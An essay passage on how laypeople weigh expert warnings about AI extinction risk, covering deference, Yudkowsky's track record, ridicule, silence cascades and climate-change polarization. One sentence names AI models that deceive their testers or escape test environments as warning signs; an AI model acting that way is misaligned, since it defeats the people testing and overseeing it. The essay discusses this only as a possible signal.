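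AI safety researchers form a close-knit network, so fifty warnings from inside it are much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones. The same is true of fifty commentators who laughed at the idea because their colleagues did. Goldman's principle is that opinions wholly dependent on one another should count as only one. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that this does not hold in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to miss one kind of case. If a listener doesn't know whether a thinker is any good, careful people's decision to follow him rather than somebody else should count in his favor.

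Goldman considers track records the most promising way for laypeople to judge experts. Most people can't now assess a prediction that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it by looking up. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so laypeople can only check predictions about what happens along the way.

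To use any of these tests, a novice may also need some of the expertise she lacks. Before she can count the experts on AI extinction, for example, she has to decide whether they are the people who build neural networks or the people who have spent years studying how AI could go wrong.

### When the argument speaks for itself

In a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky argued that an expert's authority should count for little once you have the arguments themselves. He compared authority to nighttime in an example where a sprinkler runs for part of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery. Learning that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but not if you already know the sprinkler is on, because the night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Similarly, a claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts.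 An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments no longer needs that evidence. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent present equally good technical cases about rocks, and the references check out, the geologist's fame should count for almost nothing.

This is a sound reply to anyone who understands the arguments about AI and still dismisses them because of who made them. Yudkowsky himself limited it to listeners who can follow the technical case, since to anyone else the arguments are just "impressive noises". He also granted that an experienced authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, so reliance on authority never disappears completely.

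For most people, those exceptions cover nearly everything they hear about AI risk. Few can judge whether training gives a model the goals its builders intended. The argument that AI could cause human extinction can't be checked line by line like a proof, and specialists who know it well still disagree about how strong it is. Some of the evidence is inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. And the argument a person gives in public is often only part of what convinced them.

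A reader who can't tell good arguments from bad ones may be right to resist an argument she can't refute. A clever false argument looks as good to her as a true one, so finding an argument convincing gives her almost no evidence that it is true. Scott Alexander defends this kind of caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He says he has never heard a coherent rebuttal of certain strange philosophical arguments, such as Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, and has never met anyone who fully accepts them either. The argument that AI could cause extinction must have sounded equally strange to many people. It was sensible for them to look at who believed it, but they then had to decide which people deserved trust.

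### Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky, who had recently begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, by his track record. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance and takes the risk seriously, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

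Some of the predictions he collected had clearly failed:

- In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Some of Yudkowsky's other predictions looked overconfident. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power suddenly creating a system that could improve itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky's early case for AI risk had serious gaps, yet Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50% even then.

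Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that the post had not done enough to support its conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved. He also thought some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because he lacked the usual credentials. A record of this kind is a much better reason for doubt than a missing degree, because it bears directly on how often he raises false alarms. If it leads a listener to think that Yudkowsky would warn half the time when there was no danger, instead of a fifth of the time, his warning raises her estimate of the danger from 10% to 15% instead of 31%.

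Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but had been right about which ideas to take seriously. He considered the effective altruism community's shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list. Yudkowsky has separately claimed that events have supported his views more than Hanson's, and that his early judgment of how important human-level AI would be has held up well.

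Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied to Ngo that the exact probabilities matter when people have to decide what to do. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone should value preventing an extinction-level pandemic 10,000 times less than she otherwise would, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts the chance below 50% should discount the same work by less than half.

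Ngo and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason not to adopt his near-certainty on his word, but a poor reason to ignore the risk, especially now that people with very different records, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also warn about it.

### Crying wolf

A broader version of the track-record objection applies to everyone who warns about AI. At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit, the columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo compared fears about AI to earlier fears about trains and electricity.

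Past fears of technology are a weak comparison for warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several people died, but neither was a fear of extinction. A closer case is the man in Hawaii who sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that he was wrong, whereas leading AI experts are among those warning about AI.

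People also remember the Y2K bug as a false alarm. It threatened to make computers fail on January 1, 2000, but programmers had spent years fixing it, so the quiet New Year does not show that the warnings were wrong.

Critics of AI safety have more of a case about AI itself, though they rarely cite a dated prediction that failed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that false until 2043. Much of what critics count as failed prophecy was a call for precaution, which people can support without predicting a disaster. Still, some of those proposals look badly judged now. A 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit, classified models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations as potential existential threats if they were badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and nothing terrible has come of the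 release.

This defense has a weakness, however. A warning without a date can't be proved wrong, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give one. A speaker may be honestly uncertain about timing, but a listener can reasonably ask what would have led him not to warn. If the answer is "nothing", he is the alarmist in the table whose warning leaves her at 10%. A speaker can avoid this by saying in advance what signs to expect before a catastrophe, such as models that deceive their testers or break out of test environments, so that people can check.

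### Strange people and strange truths

People who don't mind looking foolish are likely to be the first to voice unusual ideas, whether true or mistaken. Yudkowsky voiced both kinds with the same confidence when he warned about nanotechnology and then about AI. Being early is therefore not much evidence of good judgment.

The silence of conventional people can be misleading. Suppose respected scientists feel free to speak, and each would warn with probability 0.8 if a danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. A listener who thinks the danger has a 10% chance of being real should lower that to about 3% if one of them says nothing. Now suppose raising the subject could ruin a scientist's reputation, so she would warn with probability only 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it were not. Her silence should then lower the listener's estimate only to about 9%. Anyone who took the silence of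 respectable scientists before 2023 as proof that AI was safe needed to know how much those scientists would have risked by speaking.

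## What does ridicule do to an idea and to the people who might repeat it?

A scientist who warns about a strange-sounding danger risks being laughed at by colleagues. That laughter could convince people that the danger isn't real, or it could leave their opinions unchanged but make them unwilling to voice them. An outsider would have trouble telling these effects apart, because either way few people defend the idea in public. But better arguments can help only with disbelief, and do little for someone who already agrees and is afraid to say so.

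### Does mockery change what people believe?

A direct test comes from Hungary, where Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 people online. They played everyone a recording claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were exploiting the country in secret. Each person then heard one of four further recordings:

- a rebuttal that used facts and figures
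- a speech that made fun of people who believe such theories, lumping them in with believers in "Lizard Men"
- an appeal for sympathy with the groups the theory blamed
- a weather forecast

Among the 709 people who listened to the end, the rebuttal and the mockery both reduced belief slightly, while the appeal for sympathy had no reliable effect. Compared with the weather forecast, the rebuttal lowered belief by *d* = 0.27 and the mockery by *d* = 0.20, though the result for mockery narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). If half of an audience would otherwise have believed the theory, an effect of 0.20 would reduce that share to about 42%.

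Even this modest effect may be partly due to argument, because the mocking speech made fun of the same logical flaws that the rebuttal criticized. Orosz and colleagues also measured beliefs only minutes after the speeches. They suggest that both speeches worked better when listeners thought the speaker was competent and intelligent, but their own analysis found no significant link between those ratings and how much people's beliefs changed.

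*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found mostly small effects. About half of the methods it covered tried to put people in a more critical frame of mind beforehand.

Orosz and colleagues also cite a famous story in which ridicule worked. In the 1940s, the writer Stetson Kennedy exposed the Ku Klux Klan's silly passwords and handshakes, and recruitment supposedly dropped to zero within two weeks. The story depends heavily on Kennedy's own account, which later researchers found he had embellished. *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, however, concludes that laughing at believers doesn't work and may make them defensive.

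These studies are an imperfect guide to AI. The Hungarian participants heard ridicule of an already disreputable theory that many people would want to distance themselves from. Most people who came across jokes about killer robots before 2023 had no view of AI risk to give up. For them, ridicule probably worked more like the first impressions in the source credibility experiments, whose effects were strongest among people who knew little and then faded.

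### When people take a warning as a joke

People often decide that a joke isn't meant seriously and so doesn't need an answer, which researchers call *message discounting*. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007) gave 212 undergraduates one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. The funnier students found the text, the more they liked its author and the less they argued with it in their heads, but the more they dismissed it as just a joke. In a second experiment, 204 students read a more or less funny version of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, with or without his name. The funnier version was no more persuasive at first, but its effect had grown a week later, a pattern that resembles the sleeper effect.

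Maher and Rock used humor to make a case, not to dismiss one as ridicule does. If listeners respond to both kinds of joke in the same way, a comedian's routine about AI doom would change few minds at first and perhaps a few more later, once people had forgotten that it was comedy.

People who give warnings can also weaken them by joking. Marketing researchers compared funny and serious versions of the same public service announcements and found that people thought a social problem was less important to solve after seeing the funny one. A joke may therefore help a warning reach more people but make them less likely to treat the danger as a priority.

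### Watching someone else get laughed at

Ridicule also affects bystanders. Leslie Janes and James Olson (2000) called this "jeer pressure". In two experiments, they showed people humorous videos that made fun of another person, the speaker himself, or nobody. Those who watched someone else being mocked conformed more to what they thought others believed. They were also more afraid of failing in one experiment and more alert to signs of rejection in the other. Self-mockery had no such effect. Janes and Olson later reported three similar studies in *Is It You or Is It Me?* and found more conformity in two.

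Nobody had mocked the participants, and the jokes had nothing to do with the opinions they later gave. The effect could be stronger in a research field, where the jokes are about the opinion a person is thinking of voicing and the people laughing may decide whether she gets her next job. But the experiments followed people only briefly, and none looked at what professionals say to colleagues over years.

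### Stigma by association

The sociologist Erving Goffman described in *Stigma* (1963) how discredit spreads from a stigmatized person to people close to them, such as the family of a former convict. He called this *courtesy stigma* and thought it weakened with distance. It gives people a reason to avoid or end such relationships.

Goffman also distinguished people whose stigma is known from people who can still hide theirs. A belief about AI is easy to hide. If the people who voice it are mostly those who don't mind looking foolish, the idea's public supporters will look odder than its supporters as a whole, which makes it more embarrassing for a conventional person to join them.

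Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) studied how people react to social activists. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, their participants pictured a typical feminist or environmentalist as eccentric, militant and unhygienic. In one experiment, students read about a feminist who either took part in rallies or used gentler methods, such as raising money at social events. They then all read the same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by her. Students who thought the rally-goer had written it were less inclined to take up feminist causes themselves. A study of 140 Americans found much the same effect for an environmentalist, and participants' reluctance to associate with him partly explained it.

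Jessica Lewis reported for the University of Toronto that Bashir studied how people see activists rather than what activists are like. The experiments also measured participants' intentions but not their later behavior. They still match the AI case more closely than most research on source credibility does, because participants could accept the article's point and still not want to associate with its author.

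Activists' methods seem to matter as well as their image. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* reports three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which extreme tactics reduced support for a movement because people identified with it less. Activists expected such tactics to win people over. Someone who wants a treaty on AI might likewise not sign a petition for one if she associates it with people who chain themselves to gates.

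### Silence that feeds on itself

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, proposed in 1974 that people constantly gauge which opinions are popular and that those who feel outnumbered keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who share it keep quiet too. She called this the *spiral of silence*. To test it, she asked people whether they would want to talk about a controversial subject if a stranger brought it up on a long train journey.

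The evidence for the theory is consistent but modest. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it. If half of all people speak up, that means roughly 55% of those who feel supported do so, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered. The correlation was highest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbors about issues that touched their own lives, which would be roughly 67% compared with 33%.

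Silence may be more common online. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) found that 72.1% of Reddit users who thought they were in the minority did not post their view. People in this group were half as likely to post as users who thought they were in the majority.

Most of this research supports only part of the theory. It shows that people who feel outnumbered talk less, but researchers would have to track opinion over time to show that silence leads to more silence. Tamas Bodor reviewed 32 of the studies and concluded that 28 did not account for timing.

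A spiral of silence can leave most members of a group wrong about what the others think, a condition psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*. In the 1970s, for example, most white Americans supported desegregation but believed that most others favored segregation. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) cites a finding that even climate scientists underestimate how concerned their fellow experts are.

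Geiger and Swim tested whether such mistakes keep people quiet. Few students at Pennsylvania State University doubted climate change, but only 30% of 89 students in a pilot survey realized that most others were concerned. The researchers then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a project with four classmates when the conversation turns to the weather. The students rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who knew that most others were concerned averaged −0.23, and those who thought most others were doubtful averaged −0.85. Their beliefs about the American public as a whole made no difference.

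That comparison can't show what caused what, so in a second study Geiger and Swim changed what students believed about their classmates. In classrooms, 194 students gave their opinions on electronic clickers and then saw a graph that supposedly summarized the answers. Geiger and Swim had made two graphs in advance, one in which most of the class was concerned about climate change and one in which most was not. They then announced a group discussion. Students were more willing to take part if the graph showed that others agreed with them, whether they were concerned or doubtful. Being on the side that was supposedly gaining support made no difference.

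Students who thought they were in the minority expected to seem less competent, and this partly explained their reluctance to speak, while expecting classmates to dislike them did not. Earlier research on confronting prejudice had found that people mostly feared being disliked, and Geiger and Swim suggest that their result differs because their subject is scientific. If they are right, a critic who says that "doomers" don't understand how neural networks work is using an especially effective kind of ridicule.

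Because every student saw one of the two graphs, the study can't show whether agreement encouraged people to speak or disagreement discouraged them. A much larger test, *What we think others think about climate change* (Geiger, Köhler, Delabrida and colleagues, 2023), also gives reason for caution. It surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, but telling them the true figure changed little beyond a tiny increase (0.05) in their willingness to express their view. This may have had less effect than the graphs because a whole country is more remote than the people in the room.

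### How one convert can tip a field

Even if each person is only slightly influenced by others, the effect on a whole group can be very large. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains this with a model in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, elections and walking out of a boring lecture. It also fits researchers deciding whether to admit publicly that a danger worries them.

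Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each will speak only after a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks first. The person with threshold 1 then joins her, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 instead had a threshold of 2, the first person would speak and nobody would follow.

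The table adds two ways in which a respected colleague could restart the process.

| Field | Thresholds | People who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each threshold | 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 |
| One person slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 1 |
| The same, but the researcher with threshold 3 decides to speak regardless | 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, … 99 | 100 |
| The same as the second row, but everyone counts the first speaker as two people | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 100 |

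In the third row, retirement or a guilty conscience might be enough to make a researcher speak. In the fourth, the first speaker is so eminent that one warning from him reassures people as much as two from anyone else.

The model also works for more realistic groups. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the number of people who join rises gradually to about six as thresholds become more varied, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Two groups with the same average threshold and almost the same spread can therefore differ greatly in how many people join.

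Personal ties also affect whether someone joins. Granovetter imagines a woman who will join in once half of a crowd of 100 has. So far 48 people have, including 15 of her 20 friends in the crowd. If she counts friends double, the crowd looks to her like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. But friends who hold back also count double. A crowd with one person at each threshold should have joined in completely, but when he added friendships to his simulations, it most often stopped at a single person. An eminent scientist is different because nearly everyone in the field gives him extra weight.

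This makes it risky to infer what people think from how many speak. The first two fields in the table differ by only one researcher in 100, yet a journalist would describe one field as united in alarm and the other as calm apart from one crank.

The number of experts warning about AI risk is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some who join late may have believed in the danger for years and waited until it was safe to say so, and each of them provides new information about what experts think. Others may be repeating the warning without having judged it themselves, which adds no evidence. The model predicts the same number of speakers in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask researchers privately before the public mood shifted.

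Granovetter did not test the model on real groups, and it may exaggerate how fragile these processes are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that it treats people as perfectly consistent, so that someone with a threshold of 2 will wait forever for a second speaker. They replaced the fixed rule with a probability:

P(speaks) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*m* × (threshold − number already speaking)))

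The larger *m* is, the more strictly people stick to their thresholds. With *m* = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who has seen one person speak has a 45% chance of speaking. Gaps of one person then rarely stop a cascade, and some groups without a natural first speaker start speaking by chance. If real researchers are this inconsistent, a field that stays silent for many years is probably missing more than one speaker. Either nearly everyone has a lot to lose by speaking, or few people believe in the danger.

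Scott Alexander's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar process called a *respectability cascade*, in which each respectable person who takes up a taboo position makes it safer for someone still more respectable to do so. He thinks it can also run backward, as when a harmless phrase acquires a bad reputation and respectable people drop it one after another until using it really is evidence about the speaker. A label like "doomer" could lead respectable people to abandon a belief in the same way.

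### True and false alarms spread the same way

In Granovetter's model, people change what they do but not necessarily what they believe. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, adds changes in belief. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The more they hear others talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so they talk about it too. Some do so because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they want approval or fear seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an *availability cascade* and note that activists, journalists and companies try to start such cascades.

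They were mainly worried about false alarms. One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical waste dump, from which the government moved hundreds of families around 1980. They argue that the panic went far beyond what the evidence of harm justified. But they also recognized that a cascade can force a government to deal with a real danger it has neglected.

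A burst of alarm about AI, like the one in September 2026, doesn't by itself show who was right, and neither do the years of dismissal before it.

### Did people in AI keep quiet?

Some evidence suggests that AI researchers hid their concerns, but much of it is anecdotal. Stuart Russell wrote that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern before" were privately coming to think the issue was very serious. Scott Alexander quoted the remark in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about human-level AI in the early 2000s had put a person on the "lunatic fringe". He was describing the stigma on the technology itself, which anyone who warned about it would also have faced.

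Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a talk on "breaking the taboo" around AI safety. The speaker told of a young researcher who studied the subject in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, and later learned that the professor had also been studying it in secret. This would be a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance, but the story reached Alexander's readers third-hand, and people tend to embellish stories like it. Alexander, like Russell, also wanted the field to take the risk more seriously. Senior colleagues may have told Russell what he hoped to hear out of politeness.

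The organizers of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI clearly believed that people were holding back. Their introduction said that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Hundreds of people signed within weeks of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, as you would expect in a cascade, where each person who speaks up makes it easier for others to do so. But GPT-4 had come out in March, so many signatories may have become worried only recently.

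Anonymous surveys offer a better check, because respondents have no reason to fear ridicule. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is more concern than most of the field expressed publicly at the time, but it is low enough that many of those researchers could have kept quiet because they thought other subjects were more important, rather than because they feared ridicule.

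Some researchers hadn't looked into the subject. One attendee of a 2016 AI safety conference co-hosted by the White House came away thinking that none of the researchers there knew the arguments about controlling advanced AI. He then admitted that he hadn't asked them, and that many might have found the arguments reasonable without saying so.

Yoshua Bengio gave another reason in 2023, when he explained why he had not taken the danger seriously earlier. He emphasized how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm. A researcher in that position avoids the conclusion even in private, so a friendlier reception for the people giving the warnings would have made little difference to Bengio.

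## Do people reject warnings that seem to come from the other side? The case of climate change

Ridicule makes it socially risky to repeat an idea in front of colleagues. Party politics can make it risky among friends and family, because agreeing with a warning that sounds like the other side's view can look disloyal. Climate change offers the longest record of this. Scientists were warning Congress about it in the 1980s, and pollsters have asked about it ever since. Over that time, Republicans and Democrats went from roughly agreeing to disagreeing about whether the planet was warming at all.

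### Why accepting a warning can feel disloyal

*Identity-protective cognition* is the tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep a person in good standing with his or her group. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, did much to develop the idea. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about climate change. His coworkers might shun him, just as colleagues in Boston might shun an English professor who called climate change a hoax. Neither has enough influence for their beliefs to affect the climate, so each is personally better off believing what the people around them believe.

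Kahan thinks people seek out information that suits their group and find reasons to reject the rest, without noticing that they do it. They decide who is an expert in the same way, so someone who only counts scientists on her own side will sincerely conclude that most scientists agree with her. As a result, a whole society can fail to act on a danger that threatens all of its members.

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) tested how people judge experts in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. They asked roughly 1,500 American adults to advise a friend on whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. For climate change, the author was an invented MIT professor with a Harvard doctorate and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw the same photograph and credentials, but some read an excerpt warning that human activity was causing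 dangerous warming, while others read one saying it was too early to conclude that.

The researchers sorted people by values rather than by party. *Hierarchical individualists* are comfortable with social rank and dislike collective interference in people's decisions, while *egalitarian communitarians* want more equality and more collective responsibility. When the professor warned of danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. Despite his excellent credentials, people who disliked his conclusion were less likely to consider him an expert.

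In the 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues tested whether ignorance could explain the divide. They had 1,540 Americans rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and take a test of scientific knowledge and numerical skill. Egalitarian communitarians gave an average rating of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists 3.15. If hierarchical individualists doubted the risk because they didn't understand the science, the more knowledgeable among them should have been more worried. They were slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.12), while more knowledgeable egalitarian communitarians were slightly more worried (0.08). Both correlations are tiny, and −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the differences between people. The finding that knowledge did not close the gap is solid, but the much more famous claim that knowledge widens it turned out to be less well supported.

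### Loyalty or trust?

James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that much of this evidence may instead reflect people who sincerely want the right answer but trust different sources.

The Bayesian listener who thought a danger had a 10% chance of being real cut her estimate of the speaker's reliability from 60% to 23% when he warned her of it. Someone just as unsure of the speaker, but already 90% sure of the danger, would raise that estimate to 73% after the same warning. They would end up 50 points apart even though neither cares what other people think of them. The MIT professor experiment therefore can't distinguish loyalty from ordinary inference.

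If people reject a warning to protect their standing, better evidence won't help much until agreeing becomes socially safe. But if they only distrust the source, a source they trust could persuade them.

An experiment on numerical skill comes closer to separating the two explanations. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave people the results of an invented study of a skin cream, like these:

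| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. People with better numerical skills were much more likely to see that patients did better without it. The researchers then showed other people the same numbers as the results of a study on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. This time the answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the people who were best with numbers. On this account, good reasoners use their skill to reach the answer their side prefers. Trust in the source shouldn't matter here, because the question is only what the numbers indicate.

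The idea spread widely, but the result about skill has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce it in a large study with an analysis fixed in advance. Kahan had objected that the samples in earlier failed replications were small or unrepresentative. To address this, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, consulted one of the original researchers about the sample and recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study. They used the same numbers and five political topics. People with better numerical skills gave more correct answers whether or not the answer suited their politics.

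People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. The difference was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for what people already believed about the topic, so loyalty, or something like it, still had an effect. On climate specifically, *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people's judgments of invented studies matched their attitudes. It also reports that more numerate people were better at telling the studies apart, although some of its results on numeracy were inconclusive.

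Telling people about the scientific consensus has mostly not driven the two sides further apart, though Kahan's theory implies that it should. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected some misperceptions and slightly raised belief and worry, with larger effects among people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists. It did not directly increase support for public action. So bias toward one's own side seems real but modest enough that people can still learn from a warning they don't like.

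### James Hansen's testimony

In June 1988, during a heat wave and severe drought, James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the warming of recent years was a real trend and not natural variation. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and had built one of the leading climate models. His testimony made the front page of *The New York Times* and brought the greenhouse effect to many Americans' attention.

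Most of the scientists described in a 1989 *Science* article, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", accepted that greenhouse gases would warm the planet but thought Hansen had claimed more certainty than the data allowed. He was right about the trend, but the planet then warmed less than his middle scenario had projected, mainly because emissions of methane and refrigerant gases grew more slowly than he had assumed.

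Politicians had not yet taken sides. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president in 1988, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The first dispute over Hansen's credibility came in 1989, when Bush's budget office altered his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain. Hansen said so at a public hearing led by Senator Al Gore.

Even without a party divide, warnings about climate change led to little policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from cutting their emissions. Democrats who fully accepted the science voted for the resolution, so the cost of acting was an obstacle to policy before distrust of the messengers became one.

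### Did Al Gore polarize the issue?

Al Gore wrote a book about the environment in 1992, served eight years as Bill Clinton's vice president and narrowly lost the 2000 presidential election. He then became the world's most famous climate campaigner. Many people argue that his prominence led Republicans to see global warming as a Democratic cause.

The argument relies on *elite cues*, which are signals from a politician, party or other prominent figure about what position followers should take. As *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains, few people can judge the science, so they use shortcuts such as their party's position. A cue from an opponent can push people toward the opposite position.

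*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) provides the best evidence that people reject climate warnings that seem to come from the other side. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into measures of climate skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They used software to count how often politicians of each party appeared in news coverage of the issue. Changes in skepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, including among Republican voters. An experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online also supported the idea that the cues caused some of the skepticism. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, Merkley and Stecula argue that even mainstream conservative outlets carried a mixed message, and that conservatives mostly heard Democrats and liberals calling for action.

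*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether a conservative doubted climate change, but it made no difference to doubts about evolution. Conservatives who reject evolution presumably have religious reasons that don't depend on what politicians say.

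This evidence doesn't isolate Gore's effect, and the timing only partly fits the idea that he polarized opinion. The strongest evidence linking him to polarization comes from 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty ahead of a summit in Kyoto, which Gore attended. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after that campaign. Overall opinion barely moved, but strong Democrats shifted toward the administration's view and strong Republicans shifted away from it. But Clinton was campaigning too, and industry groups were running advertisements against the treaty.

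Gore's film, *An Inconvenient Truth*, came out in 2006. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) lists it among several events that drew attention to the issue, including a 2007 report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, called the evidence of warming "unequivocal". In Pew Research Center polls, about six in ten Republicans still saw solid evidence of warming in early 2007, roughly the same as before most people had seen the film. By October 2009, about a third did. Between those polls, there was a financial crisis, Barack Obama was elected, and Democrats proposed a bill to cap carbon emissions.

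Much of the gap also arose because Democrats became more convinced. Gallup found in the late 1990s that a little under half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. If Gore helped persuade those Democrats, his success contributed to the polarization.

Grant Jacobsen (2011) found a sign that Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* did persuade some people. In the two months after its release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by about 50% in areas near a cinema that showed it, relative to other areas. There is also little reason to think the film's alarming tone made it less persuasive. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Bridging the climate change divide*, cite a meta-analysis in which frightening messages reliably made people's attitudes more favorable to what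 the messages recommended.

Republican leaders had not united against climate policy by then either. In 2008 Gore's organization ran a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, joined Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in calling for action on climate change. John McCain, that year's Republican presidential nominee, proposed a cap on emissions. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years.

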